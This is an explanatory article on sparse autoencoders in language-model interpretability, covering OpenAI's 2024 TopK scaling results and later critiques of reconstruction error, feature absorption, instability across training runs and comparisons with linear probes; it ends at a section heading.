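# The debate over whether sparse autoencoders are useful, and OpenAI's part in it

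## Sparse autoencoders and OpenAI's June 2024 scaling results

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, showed that an SAE could extract recognisable concepts from a very small language model. In June 2024 OpenAI published a method for training very large SAEs and applied it to GPT-4. Researchers have since disagreed about how much SAEs miss, whether the parts they find are real, and whether they do anything that simpler tools cannot, and both sides cite OpenAI's numbers.

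### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running list, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, that list has 768 entries. The obvious way to interpret such a model is to look for the text that makes each neuron respond.

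Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the model is supposed to represent internally, usually as a direction in activation space, and so as a pattern across many neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Packing in these extra directions causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active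 feature that overlaps with it. If each feature is rarely active, few overlapping features are active on the same token, and the interference is small enough for the model to tolerate.

In the smallest case of superposition, a single number represents two features, with positive values standing for the first and negative values for the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, can recover both features almost perfectly as they become rare. Any purely linear readout of that number leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

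Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could keep all its features at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a polysemantic neuron produces a lower loss without superposition. It has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens remain possible whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Partly for this reason, Anthropic gave up on training models with sparse activations to get neurons that each represent one feature, and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training. In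 November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still listed superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A linear probe is an older tool that does not rely on a theory of superposition. It is a simple classifier that detects a concept directly from a model's activations. The researcher collects labeled examples, such as text marked French or not French, and fits one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum predicts the label. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The researcher also has to choose the concept beforehand.

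An SAE works without labels. It receives an activation, re-describes it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. Each entry in the long list is a latent. The hope is that each latent will correspond to one feature, though nothing in the training guarantees it. In the standard version, for an activation $x$, the encoder and decoder are

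$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here $z$ holds the latents and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each row of $W_{enc}$ acts as a detector for one latent, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that this latent adds back when it is active. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

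The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero by penalizing the sum of their absolute values. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. L0 is the number of latents active on a token.

Anthropic's first SAEs of this type worked on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and had between 512 and 131,072 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Some tracked very specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the best-known example. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million alive.

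### OpenAI's recipe

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024). The researchers trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and ranged in size up to GPT-4 itself. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model.

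Their main change was to drop the L1 penalty. The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose there is one latent, its direction is exactly right, and the correct amount of it is $a$. Training the SAE to minimise $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the latent's value, gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is always too small. This happens because the penalty grows with the size of a latent, while the researcher only wanted to limit how many are active.

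Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

With TopK, the loss is the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. To check that this had removed shrinkage, OpenAI's researchers froze a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searched for better values for those latents. The better values were larger on average in ReLU SAEs, as shrinkage predicts, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. Using them closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must also help in some other way. Compared with other designs that tackle shrinkage, TopK did best overall, although at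 32,768 latents the Gated SAE reconstructed activations about as well.

TopK also has drawbacks. It uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, regardless of how complex the token is. An SAE trained with one value of $k$ also reconstructs badly when run with a much larger value. A successor called BatchTopK sets the average number of latents per token across a batch and lets the number vary between tokens.

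### Dead latents

A latent that never makes the top $k$ gets no training signal, so it stays dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI reduced this share with two measures. First, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction that it writes. Second, an auxiliary loss trains the dead latents. At each step, a group of them (typically the 512 with the largest values) tries to rebuild the part of the activation that the SAE missed, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Their squared error, multiplied by a small weight such as 1/32, is added to the main loss. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the computation.

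Only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE were dead. That leaves roughly 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's SAE of twice the size. The low share of dead latents is due mostly to the two countermeasures and less to TopK, since OpenAI's smaller ReLU baselines also had few dead latents.

The auxiliary loss was still in use in 2026, when *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search, used it to cut dead latents from about 2,713 to about 38 out of 9,216. OpenAI's recipe seems to have been enough for GPT-4 and its relatives, but the auxiliary loss does not work on every model. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Simon, Adams and Zou trained the same kind of SAE on many sorts of model. They found settings with no dead latents for every language model they tried, while on some protein and vision models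 most latents died, and the auxiliary loss could not bring the worst cases below 75% dead. They traced this to activations whose average is large compared with their variation from token to token. Latents that point away from the average are then negative from the start and stay negative. Subtracting the average before training removed most of the problem.

### The scaling law and its floor

With training under control, Gao and colleagues could ask how reconstruction improves as SAEs grow. They measured error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. For SAEs on GPT-4 trained until they stopped improving, with $n$ latents and $k$ active, they fitted

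$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as latents are added. The second does not contain $n$ at all, so it works as a floor.

Take $k = 32$ and $n = 131{,}072$. Then $\ln k \approx 3.47$ and $\ln n \approx 11.78$. The first exponent comes to about −1.51, which gives 0.220, and the second to about −1.61, which gives 0.199. The predicted error is 0.419. The same sum for other settings gives:

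| Active latents (k) | Total latents (n) | Part that more latents reduce | Floor | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

At $k = 32$, increasing the number of latents 128-fold reduces the error from about 0.42 to about 0.30, and adding more would never reduce it below about 0.20. The rows for 16.8 million latents are extrapolated from the fit. OpenAI lacked the compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so it could not include that SAE in a consistent series.

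The researchers had not expected a floor, because an SAE of unlimited size could in principle rebuild anything, but the curves fitted much worse without one. They guessed that activations contain material with varying amounts of structure, some of it close to pure noise. When they trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions, error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. Because noise is hard to compress, some noise in the activations would bend the curve as they saw. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explores another possibility, that features spread over several dimensions distort the scaling.

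The value of the floor is somewhat uncertain because it comes from extending a curve well past the data. In the conference version, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also fit error against training compute $C$, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's, and get $L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$. The floor of 0.09 in this second fit is also extrapolated well past the data, but it measures something different because training stops at the compute-efficient point and the number of latents is not held fixed.

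Two other trends suggest that compute requirements will rise with scale. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error at the same $k$, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. The number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder also grew with its number of latents, $n$, roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for autoencoders trained on GPT-4.

### Four measures of quality

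Low reconstruction error is a poor goal by itself. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, but it would explain nothing. They therefore propose four other measures of SAE quality.

Downstream loss measures how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Researchers usually report it relative to zero-ablation, which means setting the whole activation to zero. A score of 100% means the reconstruction doesn't worsen the predictions at all, and 0% means it worsens them as much as zero-ablation does. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on this scale.

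Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 units (an invented figure), an SAE scoring 98.2% would still raise it by 0.18, and near the top of the performance range even small reductions in loss take a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. For GPT-4 with this SAE spliced in, it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. That figure is much more informative than the 98.2% score for the same SAE. It shows that the part of the activation the SAE discarded, at only one layer, mattered to GPT-4's predictions. It does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do a great deal.

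Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in a 2024 comment that the compute measure is very hard to calculate because it requires information about smaller language models that most researchers do not have. He considered it a useful addition to the older score, not a replacement. Few groups outside the large companies could calculate it for a frontier model.

**Probe loss.** If a good SAE ought to find certain concepts, one can check for them. The researchers assembled 61 yes-or-no datasets, covering things such as sentiment, the language of a text and a person's occupation. For each dataset they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the best:

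$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\right]$$

Here $y$ is the label, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the TopK step, and $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. The score on GPT-4 improved during training, although the SAE was trained without labels, and it beat the baseline of 0.600 (lower is better).

That baseline was the best single channel of the residual stream, meaning one entry of the activation. The superposition hypothesis implies that single entries will be poor detectors, so an SAE should beat them. OpenAI did not compare its latents with a trained dense probe, which reads all the entries at once. Other researchers made that comparison in 2025. OpenAI's result supports the claim that SAE latents are better units than raw channels, but it doesn't show whether they are the best way to detect a concept.

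**Explainability.** A short description of a latent can sound right and still be too broad. The paper gives the example of a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case, so its recall is good, but it also predicts many activations that never happen, so its precision is poor. To test both with little compute, the researchers used Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents, with only slightly worse precision.

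They then ran GPT-2 small with each real latent replaced by a simulated one, computed only from that latent's token patterns. At best, the model predicted text better than a simple table of word pairs would. Most of what the SAE had reconstructed remained unexplained, according to the 2025 version. This is partly a failing of the explanations rather than the latents, because the patterns can express only simple rules.

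**Ablation sparsity.** Removing a latent that stands for one thing should change only a few predictions. The researchers removed latents one at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible tokens changed over a window of 16 positions. The effective fraction of scores affected was 10 to 14% for SAE latents, against 60% for single residual-stream channels.

On GPT-2 small, all four measures generally improved with more total latents, but no single number of active latents ($k$) was best. Raising $k$ made token-pattern explanations worse but improved probe loss and ablation sparsity, until $k$ approached 768, the dimension of the residual stream, and the latents were no longer usefully sparse. The paper says that more work is needed on which measures matter for practical uses.

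### What OpenAI said was missing

OpenAI warned in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that many latents activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode, and that there was no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents, which would be hard even with the new method. An SAE also covers only one point in the model, so it does not show how the model computes a feature or what later layers do with it.

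OpenAI's researchers reported that unclear latents were a bigger problem in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small, though they thought better methods and greater scale might fix it. They also trained the autoencoders on stretches of only 64 tokens, probably too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao, the paper's first author, also said that SAEs might not capture some kinds of information efficiently, such as circular features, and that SAEs on the residual stream were not quite the right tool for finding circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a behaviour. He expected such problems to take a year or two to work out. He hoped the paper's recipe would let researchers "bump into the limitations faster", with less doubt about whether a badly trained SAE was to blame.

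## From 2024: what SAEs miss and how they divide concepts

Critics argue that SAEs leave out a part of the activation that the model needs. They also argue that the latents may reflect the SAE's training more than the units the model computes with.

### The dispute over "pathological" errors

In March 2024, three months before OpenAI's paper, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Gurnee then moved the original activations the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstruction errors, which Gurnee called pathological, changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random shifts did, depending on the layer.

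Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that Gurnee's random errors were too mild a comparison, because real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while the random errors treated every direction alike. They built a more realistic error by taking the difference between two random vectors generated with the same averages and correlations as real activations. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Over about 2 million tokens, both kinds of error generally changed GPT-2's predictions by about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why.

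Neither side used OpenAI's SAEs. The reply suggests that SAE errors are mostly no worse than realistic errors of the same size, but those also do damage. OpenAI's 10% compute estimate for GPT-4 suggests that the damage can be large. Some evidence also suggests that a list of latents leaves out how they fit together. Small changes to a real GPT-2 activation barely affect the output, but *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such stability around artificial activations assembled from SAE latents.

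### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) started from the error floor in OpenAI's scaling law. They asked what makes up the part of the activations that SAEs leave unexplained, which they call dark matter.

They collected about 247,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and passed them through two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope (from Google DeepMind) and Llama Scope. For each SAE they then fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation:

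$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

The predicted part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and whatever remains is the nonlinear error. If the SAE has simply not learned some feature yet, the gap should show up mostly in the linear part, because a linear map can roughly read off how much of a direction is present and write it back. The size of the nonlinear part is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

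FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained, and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that the reconstruction and the linear correction explain together.

The errors were surprisingly predictable. The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, with lower values for wider SAEs. A linear probe could also predict the size of the error on each token, explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in most cases. Large SAEs mostly had high errors on the same tokens as small ones.

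The most important result for scaling is that widening SAEs, with the number of active latents held fixed, reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. This result comes from two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In one 16,000-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the two parts were about equal, so if the pattern holds, widening that SAE could remove at most about half of its error. Allowing more active latents per token did reduce the nonlinear part, but it made the SAE less sparse.

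Engels and colleagues only extrapolate to SAEs wider than those in Gemma Scope, so the pattern may not hold there. They draw a flat line through the nonlinear error and fit the total error with a curve that levels off above that line. If the fit is right, even enormous SAEs would keep some linear error as well as the nonlinear error. At the other layers they examined in detail, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat with width, though they had fewer SAEs to judge by.

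Several checks suggest that the split is real. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, against 54% of the linear error, and the latents of the SAE trained on nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable. Adding either part back to the reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error is not just noise with no effect on the model. Little of the nonlinear error seems to come from the encoder activating the wrong latents, because a slower, more careful method of choosing latents cut the total error by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

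OpenAI guessed that the floor came from material with little structure, possibly noise. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) supports a different explanation, that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a few straight directions can only approximate. Zaher and colleagues fitted a version of OpenAI's scaling law without the floor to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. Error fell with width at different rates in different layers, and measurements of the activations' geometry predicted those differences better than depth did. In tests on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions governed how fast error fell, while curvature governed how much error remained at the largest width. There is less evidence on the floor itself, because most Gemma layers had SAEs of only two widths in common, too few to estimate it. Where Zaher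 and colleagues could estimate the floor, it followed the predicted order.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The second complaint is about the latents themselves. The older observation is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. One of Anthropic's 2023 SAEs had a latent that activated on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. Either division might suit some purpose, but the SAE's size determines which one the researcher sees.

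Splitting is fairly harmless as long as the researcher can find all the pieces. Feature absorption is worse because it leaves hard-to-notice gaps in what a latent detects. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered it by looking for latents that track a word's first letter. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S, and did so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 is perfect). But it did not activate on the word "short", although Gemma could spell the word. A latent specific to "short" activated instead.

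The sparsity rule encourages this. "Short" always starts with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active latents. The SAE can reconstruct the input just as well with one by having the "short" latent write both directions and switching off the "starts with S" latent for that word. Under OpenAI's TopK rule, this frees a slot for another latent.

In the Gemma case, the "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the right first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, removing the latent no longer made a significant difference. They also produced absorption in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE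 recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption occurred when one feature appeared only alongside another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, though they did not test OpenAI's. Changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it. First letters are an easy case because anyone can check the answer. A latent that seemed to track deception could have the same kind of gap, and nobody would know which cases it missed.

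Matryoshka SAEs are the main attempt at a fix. The design, from Bussmann and colleagues (2025), trains SAEs nested inside one another. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full list. An early "starts with S" latent therefore has to fire on "short" even if a later latent covers that word, because the smallest SAE would otherwise reconstruct "short" badly. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that on Gemma 2 2B it substantially reduces absorption and splitting while keeping reconstruction competitive. The design takes more compute to train, and it does not guarantee that the same latents appear in each run.

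Martin-Linares and Ling tried to extract a stable core of latents by repeatedly training a 65,000-latent Matryoshka SAE and keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, they had 197. But they copied the kept latents' encoder directions from each round to the next, so the result shows that those latents stayed useful. It doesn't show that independent runs would rediscover them.

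### TopK latents that fail on paraphrases

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also fail to activate because it falls just outside the $k$ largest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents that activate on a text stay active when the text is reworded. They trained TopK SAEs with three widths and three values of $k$ on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the layer OpenAI had used. They were most interested in rare latents, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, because wider SAEs are supposed to add these.

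| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents (k) | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Rare latents still active after rewording | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Total latents | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Rare latents still active after rewording | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Width had almost no effect on the reliability of rare latents, but raising $k$ made them much less reliable, even as reconstruction improved. With a larger $k$, more latents have scores close to the cutoff, and a slight change in wording can push one below it. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

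OpenAI had found that raising $k$ improved probe loss and ablation sparsity, so its measures did not capture this drawback. An extra training term reduced the problem by keeping a latent ranked above its closest competitors on the reworded text. It raised the reliability of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining failures may be correct behaviour, because a rare latent may track a particular word that the paraphrase removed.

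### Whether latents are basic units

Some researchers had hoped a large enough SAE would converge on the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version of this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, choosing that layer to match OpenAI's work.

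To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented. As a shortcut, they classed a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size, including one that activated on "make sure".

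Larger SAEs also combined concepts that smaller ones kept apart. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time, so the sparsity rule favours a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five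 options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. This is good evidence that many latents are partly compounds, but weaker evidence that they are entirely compounds. The result also comes from SAEs far smaller than OpenAI's 16-million-latent one. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several SAE sizes and use whichever suits the task.

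### Different training runs, different latents

If an SAE uncovers a model's own features, training it again from a different random start should give much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tried this with the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

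For an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of latents were shared between runs. The figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. These unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear, such as one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

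TopK SAEs, which OpenAI's recipe uses, were less consistent between runs than ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. More latents and a higher $k$ also reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

Later work suggests the instability is only partial. According to Delisle and Tan (2026) in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the spaces spanned by unstable latents largely recur across runs even when the individual latents do not, and that the stable latents carry most of the useful signal. On this view, different runs often find the same information but divide it into different latents. That is reassuring for reconstruction, but less so for interpreting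 individual latents.

An SAE can achieve good reconstruction before its latents have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction came close to the reference with only 5 million tokens, but just 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

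### Dense latents and massive activations

SAEs also contain latents that activate on a large share of tokens, even though the method is built on sparsity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that these dense latents are not a failure of the method. They took the latents active on more than 10% of tokens at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions these latents span from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model.

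Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others make next tokens that start with a given letter more likely, or help control how confident the model's predictions are. Latents still do not match features one-to-one, because dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE uses two latents to represent both directions along one line. Sun and colleagues saw the same pairing in TopK SAEs, which they trained following OpenAI's paper.

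A few dense latents mainly reconstruct the single direction in which activations vary most, called the first principal component. This direction causes trouble for the usual measures of SAE quality. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries at a few token positions, and these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along that one direction. An SAE that gets it right scores very well, however badly it does elsewhere. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

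$$\text{error on everything else} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}$$

Delisle and Tan give the example of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The reported error was about 0.037%, and the multiplier was about 890, so the SAE missed 33% of everything outside the main direction.

The same direction also distorts rankings of which latents matter. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so several partly aligned latents can add up to the main direction while their other components cancel out. Each training run finds a different combination. Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation and damages the predictions, which makes the latent look important. In the five most affected models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents ranked most important had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random.

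An L1 penalty discourages such combinations, because a single well-aligned latent has the smallest total activation. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Gao and colleagues had dropped the penalty to avoid shrinkage. The penalty may also help explain why the ReLU SAEs in the earlier comparison were more consistent.

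OpenAI's error figures may be less affected by this problem. Its researchers scaled every activation to the same length before training, and Delisle and Tan found that normalisation greatly reduced the effect in other released SAEs. Another remedy is to remove the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across all latents, though, the rate stayed at 44–68%, even under a looser matching test than Paulo and Belrose's.

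## 2025 and 2026: tests against linear probes and random baselines

Researchers have no list of the concepts a language model really uses, so they cannot check an SAE's latents against one. Until 2025 they mostly relied on substitutes such as reconstruction error. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's paper as an example and object that such scores are easy to optimise but may not track how well anyone understands the model. They argue that if SAEs do reveal a model's concepts, they should help with some practical task even when compared with strong competing methods. OpenAI's own probe test had lacked a strong baseline.

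### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They hoped that a classifier using a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data than one using thousands of raw activation entries.

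They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They ran most of the tests on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. They scored each probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

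With plenty of clean data, they expected ordinary probes to do well, so they concentrated on four harder settings:

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Noisy labels | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
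| Shifted data | Test prompts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

A researcher who trains many SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues started with a toolkit of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, and only then looked at its test score. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and checked whether the average test score rose.

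Adding SAE probes to the toolkit did not meaningfully improve the average score. With ample, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. In the scarce and unbalanced settings, the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, again with no meaningful average gain. The toolkit method does not work when the validation data differ from the test data, so for noisy labels and shifted data the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. Logistic regression did better on average in both settings.

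In one of the shifted tasks, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

The study's results also depended heavily on the baseline. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6% when the ordinary probes used only the last token. When they gave the ordinary probes a learned way to combine tokens, the share dropped to 8.7%.

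Wider SAEs made little difference to these probes. SAEs with more active latents did better, in line with OpenAI's finding that raising $k$ improved its probe measure.

### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

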